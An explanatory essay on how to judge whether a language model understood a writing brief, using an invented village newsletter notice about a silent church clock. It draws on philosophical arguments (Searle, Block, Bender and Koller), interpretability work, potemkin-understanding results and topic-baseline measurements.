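# Judging whether a language model understood the brief it wrote to

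## What a brief asks for and what counts as understanding it

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. The brief is the request a person types, including whatever it states or implies about the topic, form, reader, limits and purpose. The reply is nearly always grammatical, coherent and natural to read, whether or not it is what the person wanted. Anyone who relies on such replies therefore has to work out whether the model understood the request or only produced something pleasant on roughly the right subject. Some people mistakenly credit a model with understanding because its prose is good, while others mistakenly deny that it understood because its prose keeps returning to the same themes.

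An invented brief gives the problem a definite shape:

> Write 200 words for a village newsletter telling residents that the church clock will not chime for six weeks from 3 March, so that people who time their day by it can plan.

### The parts of the brief

| Part | In the church-clock brief |
|---|---|
| Topic | The silence of the church clock |
| Form | A short newsletter item |
| Reader | Residents, above all those who time their day by the chimes |
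| Constraints | 200 words; six weeks; from 3 March |
| Stated purpose | People can plan |
| Implied needs | The date the chimes return; another way to tell the time |

Researchers who build tests usually work with the upper rows. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), for example, sorts requests by type of task and by constraints on format, number, length and content. The closing clause about planning fits none of those categories well, although it is the reason for writing the notice.

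*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) draws a distinction that fits the bottom row better. It divides what a good answer depends on into explicit information, which the user supplies, and implicit information, which the user assumes. The model receives only the explicit part and has to estimate the rest or ask for it. In the church-clock brief, the model can work out some of the implicit part. The end date follows from arithmetic, since six weeks from 3 March is 14 April, and it is common knowledge that residents can tell the time from phones and radios. But the model cannot tell from the brief whether the clock's hands will keep moving while the bell is silent, so a notice that tells people to look up at the clock face may send them to a stopped one. The implicit part also has no clear limit. In a British village the clocks go forward on the last Sunday of March,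 within the six weeks, and a thoughtful editor might mention this, though nobody would fault one who did not.

The missing fact about the hands is a case of underspecification, which *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates from ambiguity. An ambiguous request has more than one reading ("200 words" could mean exactly 200 or about 200). An underspecified request is clear about what the person wants but leaves out something needed to provide it. Underspecification is often harder to notice than ambiguity because a model can fill in a likely value without any sign that it has done so.

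Models meet many requirements that a prompt leaves unstated. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), left some of them out of each prompt, and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement with at least 98% accuracy. The figure rose to 70.7% for requirements about format and fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances. The models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, are old now and the percentages have probably changed, so the ordering is more useful. Without being asked, a model is more likely to include a tidy heading than a line for the resident who takes tablets at the noon chime.

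In a harder test of newer models, *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) evaluated 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks, each with a need that the user never stated. For example, a request to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may call for an exception for emergency contacts. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the scenarios. This figure can't be used to estimate how often models fail on an ordinary newsletter brief, because the tasks were for software agents and the designers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

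### Two replies

Suppose the church-clock brief gets two replies. The first is a graceful meditation on silence and attention. It begins with the quiet churchyard at noon, then discusses how rarely people really listen, and ends by inviting the villagers to notice the sounds the bell used to cover. It mentions the clock twice, gives no dates, and is exactly 200 words long.

The other is a 188-word notice in plain, unremarkable prose. It gives 3 March as the first day without chimes and 14 April as the day they return, suggests a phone alarm to people who rely on the noon bell, and asks neighbours to tell anyone who may not see the newsletter.

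The notice and the meditation are both fluent and mention the clock, but only the notice is useful to a resident who takes tablets at noon.

### How a model produces such a text

The same model could produce either reply, and by the same procedure. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, brief included, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, offers a simple illustration: a model of English should put a higher probability on "salt and pepper" than on "salt and computer". The software then draws one token at random in line with those probabilities, often after discarding the least likely candidates. This step is sampling. The chosen token joins the text, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the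 reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

P(reply | brief) = P(token 1 | brief) × P(token 2 | brief, token 1) × P(token 3 | brief, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The brief appears in every factor, so the reply always depends on its words somehow. To judge understanding, we need to know which features of the brief affect the probabilities, and how much. In one model, "church", "village" and "not chime" might make a reflective essay more likely, while "so that people can plan" has almost no effect. In another, the planning clause might determine the form of the whole reply.

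Training sets these probabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad stages of training. During pre-training, the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model. A base model has been trained only to continue text. Given the church-clock brief, it might well continue with a second writing task about the village fête, because documents that contain one such task often contain several.

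Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on example answers, then rewards replies that people prefer and penalises those they don't. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, the developer can reward correctness directly. No program can check whether a notice helps a village to plan, so for such writing developers have to rely on someone's judgement of which reply is better, and a judge in a hurry may well prefer the meditation.

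Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the available options. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options and measured in bits. Suppose a reply to the brief has only two possible openings, one that leads into the notice and one that leads into the meditation. If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is (0.9 × 0.152) + (0.1 × 3.322), or about 0.47 bits. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.08 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is 2 in the first case, about 1.38 in the second and about 1.06 in the third. In the third case, a person who asked for ten replies would probably never see the less likely opening.

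Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, applied this conversion to whole outputs from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, averaging over the tokens. Post-trained models had between a half and a fifth as many effective choices per token as their base versions, and at the start of a reply the number sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. These models are older, and the size of the drop will vary. A narrow spread isn't evidence for or against comprehension. A model might put 0.99 on the notice because the planning clause strongly influenced it or because it answers every request with a notice, and it might equally put 0.99 on the meditation.

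### What comprehension means here

Understanding the brief here means that the model represents what is wanted and why, and that this representation shapes the text, so that the text changes when the meaning of the request changes. The model represents something when its internal activity carries information about it. A model could register that residents need to plan and still write the meditation, but it would not have understood the brief.

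A mail-merge template shows why the definition includes the brief's purpose. A template with a blank for the date will print 10 March instead of 3 March if the date changes, but it prints the same notice whatever the notice is for. If the brief ended instead with "so that people can enjoy the quiet", the meditation, with a date added, would become the better reply, and a model that understands the brief should move towards it. Understanding also comes in degrees, since a model can pick up the topic and the form but miss the purpose. Trott argues for treating language understanding in general this way, as something with many sides that need many different tests.

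Knowing the subject is different from understanding the brief. A model may know a great deal about bell frames and escapements and still write a newsletter notice that is no use to its readers, while another that knows almost nothing about them could write a good one. Tests of subject knowledge don't measure this understanding. The well-known benchmark MMLU has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, and none of them involves a reader who has to plan a day. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's warning that surpassing people on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as surpassing them in the ability itself.

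Understanding a brief is also different from meeting limits that a program can count. Such limits are attractive because they leave nothing to argue about. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that uses 25 types of instruction that code can verify. A word counter would pass the meditation at 200 words and fail the notice at 188. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares requests that set the same target, such as "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Do not use more or fewer than eight words", and finds that compliance can shift with the wording.

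Some researchers score the two separately. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) gives one mark for closeness to a 35-word limit and another for getting the explanation right. For stories, *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) scores adherence to a checklist from 0 to 1 and structure and coherence from 1 to 5, then combines them as adherence × (structure − 1) / 4. On a four-item checklist (200 words, mentions the clock, gives the start date, gives the six weeks), the meditation meets two items, so even with a perfect 5 for structure it scores only 0.5. But the checklist covers only explicit requirements. Adding "six weeks from 3 March" to the final sentence would raise the score to 1, though the meditation would still lack the end date and wouldn't help anyone who needs another way to tell the time.

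Whether a model has conscious experience is a separate question. It drew public attention in 2022, when Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that its dialogue model LaMDA had become sentient. Trott wrote soon afterwards that research on language understanding needs a definition that does not require sentience. The definition above does not require it, and also leaves aside the older philosophical dispute over whether a system trained on text alone can grasp meaning.

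### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

An examiner picks questions whose answers will separate students who understand from students who don't. Someone who writes a brief for a newsletter notice just wants the notice, and anything it reveals about the writer's comprehension is a by-product. A good notice gives the date, 14 April, without explaining that the writer included it because people need to plan around it. Adding that explanation would make the notice worse.

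A person who writes an apt notice has usually understood the request, but the same inference may not hold for language models. Ananya reports a 2024 conference study in which GPT-4 and other models often failed to answer questions about AI-generated text. Nouha Dziri, who co-wrote the study, called this a paradox compared with people, who understand before they write the correct text. Current models are far stronger and may do much better on the same questions, but the study gives a reason to check whether a model understood its brief instead of assuming so because it wrote good text.

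A reply that misjudges what the user needs can also look as sound as a good one. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed details from requests to research agents, which search for sources and write reports. For a large share of requests, removing a single key detail reduced how much of the user's need the report covered. The precision of the citations did not change significantly.

Comparing several replies to the same brief is of limited help, because a model can fill a gap in the same way every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) drew ten programs for each of a set of coding tasks that left out something essential. For between 50.3% and 73.0% of those tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically. Prose differs from code, but agreement can mislead in the same way. If ten notices all directed residents to the clock face,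 that would look like knowledge that the hands still turn, even if the brief left that out.

Better evidence has to come from changing the brief, examining the model's internal activity, or questioning the model about its choices and testing the answers. Which of these an investigator can do depends on how much of the model they can see.

### Two senses of "black box"

People often call language models black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses the term for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. A function can be proprietary without being too complicated. For example, the maker of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, keeps it secret, but *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that, going by its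 documentation, it is simple enough to understand.

Outsiders can examine some language models more fully than others. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure and emits text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine every probability, along with enough code to run it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) places Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM in this group, and adds a more open group, including OLMo and Apertus, whose developers also release the training data and methods. The training data matters here too, because only it would show how many parish notices or meditations on silence a model had already seen. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that training data was among the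 topics companies disclosed least about. The average company score on the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect new indicators and newly added companies, though most of the companies scored in both years did worse.

Publishing a model's weights removes the secrecy but not the complexity. Bengio and colleagues report that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and this difficulty affects a company's own staff as well as outsiders. People can still use a model sensibly. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a view on which one can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding how it works, and a newsletter editor who has seen a hundred good notices may need only that reliability. But whether the model represented the purpose of the next notice is a question about its internals. A researcher with open weights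 can record every number the model computes while it writes about the clock and still not know which of them, if any, represent "so that people can plan".

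## What a single fluent text can show

Someone who asks a language model for a newsletter notice usually has only the brief and the reply to judge by. Decades before any program could write a decent notice, philosophers were arguing over how much such a reply can prove. The best-known arguments conclude that right answers alone never establish understanding. Their reasons differ, and some are more useful than others to an editor who wants to know whether the model understood why the village needs to hear about its clock.

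### Right answers without understanding

Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) responded to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story leaves that out. A writer makes the same kind of inference when working out that people who rely on the chimes will need another way to tell the time. Some researchers held that a program that gave such answers literally understood the story.

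Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching some Chinese symbols to others by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. The writing contains a story and questions about it, and without knowing it, he gives answers that are as good as a native speaker's but that he doesn't understand.

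The argument depends on two claims, that programs work on symbols purely by their form and that the man could run any such program without understanding Chinese. If both are true, and a computer running the program has nothing the man lacks, then running a program is never enough for understanding.

Critics usually reply that the man may not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and stored symbols does. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

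That answer doesn't satisfy a functionalist, who defines a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, a man who has memorised the rules might contain a second set of states that amount to understanding Chinese, even if he says in English that he doesn't understand it. Searle found this absurd, since the Chinese part of the man would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He accused his critics of assuming what they had to prove, but they can fairly say the same of him, because he assumes that nothing in the man understands Chinese if the man himself does not.

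Other critics suggested that if the program controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would be connected to the world. Searle replied that some of the symbols reaching him might come from a camera without his knowing it, and he would still be matching shapes. He also argued that simulating every neuron of a Chinese speaker would not help, because a man could do that with water pipes and valves and still not understand Chinese.

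Searle's argument is too broad to help in judging a brief. If he is right, a program understands as much as an adding machine does, which is nothing, whatever it writes. The notice and the meditation would then show equal understanding, and the editor would still need to know why only one of them is useful. Searle still gives behaviour some weight. He writes that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to credit it with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it, though he would withdraw that credit once he learned how it worked.

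Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) also made the verdict depend on how a system works, but it did not rule out all programs. Block started from the best version he could construct of the view that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. On that version, a system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that can do this but is not intelligent.

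Block describes a machine that would reply sensibly to anything people typed for an hour, yet he credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster". The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Suppose a large team lists every one in which at least one party's remarks are sensible, and the machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats the search with everything typed so far until the hour ends.

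Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception defeats such a claim. His own rough calculation suggests that nobody could build it. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour of conversation. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

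The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested counting sensible replies as intelligent only if the system produces them without this explosion of stored cases. Block answered that accepting this condition would concede his point, since it is a condition on internal processing. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects on different grounds, maintaining that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, so nobody has to look at its inner processes to detect it.

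A version of Block's machine could answer briefs by storing a suitable reply to every brief anyone might type. It would even pass a test in which someone alters the brief, since the altered brief would be on its list too. This is why comprehension, as defined earlier, requires the model to represent what is wanted as well as to produce a text that changes with the request.

No real model can be that machine, because it couldn't store enough replies. Block guesses that there are 10¹⁵ sensible sentences of 20 words. If the number grows at the same rate per word at other lengths, each extra word multiplies it by about 5.6, and there are roughly 10²⁵ sensible briefs of 33 words, the length of the church-clock brief. A model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers to store replies in, or one for every ten trillion briefs.

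But a simpler machine might do well enough. Block suggests combining a modest stock of conversations with tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA searched each sentence for key words and responded to the highest-ranked one, so "My father is afraid of everybody" got a question about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A model that picked up "church", "village" and "chime" and wrote a meditation on silence would be doing something similar, in much better prose.

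Block does not accept Searle's wider conclusion. He thinks some symbol-shuffling systems are intelligent, while others lack intelligence because their internal states don't affect one another the way ours do. He also reports the philosopher William Lycan's warning about relying on intuition in these cases. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with an experience.

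### Learning from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller directed their argument at language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). NLU stands for natural language understanding. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place.

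The octopus manages small talk. When the islander describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, it can congratulate her without being found out, because she supplies the meaning of its reply herself. When a bear attacks, she picks up some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it has nothing useful to send.

They treat meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, above all what a speaker is trying to do by using them. A system that learns only from text receives only the words, and they hold that it can't recover the rest from those alone. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the controversy, gives their conclusion as "language meaning cannot be learned from form alone" and traces the dispute to a 2018 argument on Twitter.

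Critics reject the claim that a model can't recover the missing side from text. People who have handled sticks and run from bears have written a great deal about both, and their writing contains information about what is heavy, what breaks, and what a rope can hold together. An octopus would learn very little of this from two islanders' messages, but it might learn enough from an internet's worth of writing to give advice that worked, even if it could never recognise a bear by sight. Someone could still refuse to call this understanding, but that would no longer be a reason to expect bad advice.

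The premise about training has also become less accurate. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone, but many current models also learn from images and from the rewards of post-training. This gives them more than the octopus had, though it is debatable whether it supplies the connection that Bender and Koller wanted.

Unlike Searle's room or Block's machine, the octopus should reply well on familiar subjects and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its messages would eventually reveal its weakness. A notice about a silent clock is closer to the small talk than to the bear, because local newsletters have printed notices about closures, repairs and changed bus times for generations. A competent notice is therefore weak evidence against the theory that the model works like the octopus. An unusual brief, or an altered version of the same brief, would test that theory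 better.

The islander's response to the catapult message is a warning for readers too. Someone who loves the church may find the meditation on silence meaningful because they remember the bell themselves.

### Understanding by mechanism

Block admitted that he couldn't say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacked. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to say what it might consist of. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its output. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish levels of understanding by the kind of connection a model has formed and the mechanism that holds it.

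In their scheme, conceptual understanding depends on features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that each correspond to a single thing or property across many descriptions. Their main example comes from a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues, who found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it was most active only when the bridge was present. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

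Forcing the feature tested whether it affects what the model writes or merely accompanies mentions of the bridge. The strange reply showed that it can affect the text. But the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum, so the reply doesn't show how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer.

State-of-the-world understanding, as Beckmann and Queloz call it, requires a model to have links between features that represent particular facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and to be able to update those links as things change. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that covers many cases without memorising each one. The evidence for such mechanisms includes "grokking", in which a network apparently memorises its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same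 time, which is hard to explain if it is only memorising more examples.

In the church-clock brief, a model with conceptual understanding would treat "the chimes", "the bell" and "the noon strike" as the same thing. A model with state-of-the-world understanding would keep track of the bell being silent from 3 March while the hands may still be turning. A model with principled understanding would have something like a general rule that people who lose a service need to know when it will return, which would apply equally to a library or a bus.

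Beckmann and Queloz think that sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one model with memorised phrases and crude shortcuts, and they don't conclude that language models understand in general. The useful question is therefore which mechanism did a particular piece of work. Several could easily contribute to one notice. "We apologise for any inconvenience" needs little more than a stock phrase, but something in the model has to work out the end date. The text gives only rough hints about which mechanism produced each part, and finding out properly takes evidence from inside the model.

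Their account is a good answer to anyone who thinks of language models as smaller versions of Block's machine. It would not change Searle's conclusion, because a man with enough time and paper could calculate every feature by hand without understanding any of the conversation.

### How far one text should change a reader's mind

An editor can leave the philosophy unsettled and still ask how much a reply should change their estimate that the model grasped the purpose of the brief. An observation supports one explanation over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

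odds after = odds before × P(observation | grasped the purpose) ÷ P(observation | matched the nouns)

The rival explanation is that the model matched the brief's nouns, as a very polished ELIZA might. The probabilities in the following table are invented. The editor starts with even odds.

| Observation | If it grasped the purpose | If it matched the nouns | Ratio | Belief that it grasped the purpose |
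|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| The text is fluent and on the subject | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| It gives the end date without being told to | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 81% |

Fluency hardly changes the estimate because a model trained as an assistant would probably write fluently on the subject whether or not it understood the brief. The end date changes the estimate a lot because the brief never asks for it, and a writer who is thinking about people's plans has a reason to work it out. A fluent notice without an end date would also be informative, leaving the editor's estimate at about 21%.

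The result also depends on the starting estimate. An editor who gave the model only a 10% chance of grasping the purpose would end at 32% on the same evidence. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the observations are independent under each explanation. For example, if we suppose that the model matched the nouns, the fluency of its text must not change the probability that it will include the date. The phone alarm in the good notice could raise the estimate further, but by less than its ratio alone would imply if the model might have taken both the date and the alarm from one stock notice.

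The 0.2 is probably the least reliable number. Public notices often give an end date, so a model might include one by default, without considering anyone's plans. If the true figure is 0.6, the final estimate drops from 81% to 58%.

Block's machine would produce the end date as readily as a thoughtful writer would, so no text could count against it, but it is physically impossible and therefore has almost no probability to begin with. Searle's man could run whatever program produced the notice. If what he lacks makes no difference to the output, then no output can show whether it is present, and an editor can ignore it. The noun-matcher is the more serious rival because it is feasible and would get some briefs wrong.

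The editor's main difficulty is estimating the probabilities. Years of dealing with other people let the editor make rough estimates for a human contributor, but those estimates may not apply to a model.

### When a test made for people misleads

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this difficulty. An examiner can test someone on a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake.

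In their notation, X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone S is a smallest set of questions such that any f in F_h that matches f\* on all of S is identical to f\*. A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly has therefore understood the concept.

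Nothing guarantees this for a model. The set of interpretations that models might hold, F_l, may include some that agree with f\* on the whole keystone but go wrong elsewhere in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. They state that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that F_h contains every mistaken interpretation in F_l, since a test designed for people would then catch them all.

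"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" looked for potemkins by testing 7 models on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. The keystone was a correct definition, which the models gave in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly in three kinds of task. In classification, it judged whether an example was a true instance. In generation, it produced an instance under set conditions, such as a slant rhyme about friendship that includes a particular word. In editing, it changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

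The table below gives the share of wrong answers on each task after a correct definition. The published classification figures are twice as high because the researchers doubled them so that guessing would score 1.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
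| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but failed to follow it when writing. When asked about the result, it answered correctly that the words didn't rhyme. The equivalent for a brief would be a model that can correctly explain what a public notice is for and then writes the meditation.

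Results varied widely around the averages. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time on generation in game theory, while Claude-3.5 made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of psychological biases. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 editing results, so the overall editing figure is mostly about payoff tables. The generation figures are based on one response for each model and concept, and the standard error is about nine points for most models, so small differences between models mean little.

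A more serious weakness is that the researchers did not give the same tasks to people. They offer selected examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, and some of these are convincing. But many people can recite the rules of a Shakespearean sonnet and still not write fourteen lines of iambic pentameter. A correct definition of such a concept isn't a keystone even for people, and failing to write a sonnet may show a lack of skill rather than of understanding. Some of the generation tasks also add conditions that have little to do with the concept, such as requiring every number in a payoff table to be different.

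Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this with a harder keystone, requiring several correct classifications as well as a correct definition before crediting a model with the concept. Performance on further classification questions improved only modestly. This suggests that using a definition as the keystone isn't the whole explanation, though the harder test doesn't replace a comparison with people.

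To look for contradictions within a model, they also asked nine models to write true and false examples of each concept and then, in a separate query, to classify their own examples. Overall, the second answer contradicted the first about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and 2% or less for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 got more than half of the editing tasks wrong.

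Another procedure needed no human graders. A model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and then graded its own answers, including some it had altered to contain a subtle error. About 31% of its grades disagreed with whether the answer was meant to be correct. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this result as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also fail to notice its own wrong answers. This assumes that every disagreement comes from a misunderstood concept, but some may come from careless reasoning. In their own illustration, Claude correctly answers that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, then rejects that answer when grading it. Claude may have miscounted the generations while knowing what a cousin is.

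*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) had reported a related gap, in which models could match or outdo people at producing material but did worse than people at answering questions about it. All seven models in the main potemkin experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, and those in the earlier study are older, so neither set of error rates should be applied to current models.

The argument about keystones doesn't depend on those rates. As Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge, a high score on one kind of question still predicts a high score on more questions of the same kind. Similarly, good closure notices predict more good closure notices. But if the next brief asks for a notice to bell-ringers, who need to know when they can practise, the earlier notices are a reliable guide only if the model tends to misread briefs in the ways a person would.

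## What the model writes when the topic is left open

The meditation on silence is almost no evidence of how the model read the brief if the same model also writes about silence when someone asks for an essay on any subject at all, or for a paragraph about railways. An editor might give the model some credit because the theme fits a clock that is about to go quiet, but if the model returns to silence whatever the request, the brief probably had little to do with the theme.

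To find out, the editor needs a baseline, which is a record of how often the model writes about each subject when the choice is open. A simple ratio then compares the brief at hand with that record:

lift = share of replies with the theme under this brief ÷ share of replies with the theme under open briefs

If the lift is close to 1, the theme would have appeared without the brief. If it is 10, something in the brief prompted the theme, though that might be a single word.

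### How to measure the baseline

1. Write several prompts that leave the subject to the model, and vary their wording so that no single phrase decides the result.
2. Run each prompt many times, always in a fresh conversation, with the same model, settings and interface as the real brief.
3. Label the subject of every reply. A person can do this, or another model.
4. Count how often each subject occurs.
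5. Give a sample of the replies to a second labeller who can't see the first set of labels, and compare the two.

A handful of replies is too few to show how often a model chooses a topic. If a model writes about silence in one open reply out of ten, there is a 12% chance that none of twenty replies will be about it. With 400 independent replies, the standard error on the 10% estimate falls to 1.5 percentage points.

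More replies don't correct a poor labeller, however. The share that the labeller reports depends on two kinds of mistake:

reported share = (true share × hit rate) + ((1 − true share) × false-alarm rate)

Labelling errors affect rare themes most. Suppose 5% of replies are about silence, and the labeller recognises 80% of those but also applies the label to 3% of the others. It will label 6.85% of replies "silence", which looks close to the true share, but about two in five of those replies will be about something else.

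### Thirty-six openings about nothing in particular

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, followed most of this procedure. They wrote 36 openings that name no subject, six in each of six styles. Some are fragments, such as "Actually," and "This article presents", others are whole sentences, such as "Let's think step by step.", and six are only punctuation. Sixteen open models from four families each generated 16,000 continuations of randomly chosen openings, 256,000 in total.

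Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the set of markers that normally surrounds a user's message and marks where an assistant model's reply should begin. Without those markers, a model tends to continue the text as if from the middle of a document. In 6.8% of the samples, a phrase repeated at least five times in a row, and they cut the text at that point. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, then labelled the subject of each sample.

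The samples covered a great deal of ground, from law and cooking to archaeology, but the families had clear leanings.

| Family | Mathematics and programming | Religion | Programming texts at advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's output and mathematics 24.6%. Llama produced more literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%), while Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

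DeepSeek wrote about religion more often than the other families did, but it wrote about mathematics or programming more than four times as often as religion. A passage of scripture would be far more surprising from GPT-OSS than from DeepSeek, and a better reason to look for a cause in the brief. The DeepSeek figure covers only two models, which differed from each other more than models in the other families generally did. The larger and smaller GPT-OSS models wrote about almost the same mix of subjects, so a baseline for one would be a fair first guess at the other's.

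The style of the opening affected which subjects the model wrote about. Mathematics and programming ranked high after conversational openings, punctuation and phrases like "Let's think step by step." Openings like "This study analyzes" led more often to medicine and biology, as one might expect, since research abstracts often begin this way. Kwon and Zou found this effect by comparing the styles directly. They also split the openings at random into two halves, and the subjects barely differed between them, but this check could not have revealed the effect because each half had the same mix of styles.

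In a more demanding check of GPT-OSS-120B's labels, Claude and Gemini models relabelled 32,768 of the samples. Each pair of labellers agreed on 72% to 75% of them, and all three agreed on 63%. Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and biology. All three labellers put mathematics and programming at more than half of what GPT-OSS wrote, which eases the reasonable worry about GPT-OSS-120B labelling its own family's output. A result that large can hold despite a lot of disagreement over labels, but a gap of two percentage points between smaller subjects is less reliable.

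Restoring the chat template changed the models' behaviour. When "Let's think step by step." was sent as a user's message, they often replied with a short question about what the user wanted to think through. In a separate comparison, 14 models wrote metaphors about time. They mostly wrote about rivers and weavers with the template, but without it they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. An editor who uses a model through an ordinary chat window therefore can't use the percentages in the table as a baseline, even for the same model.

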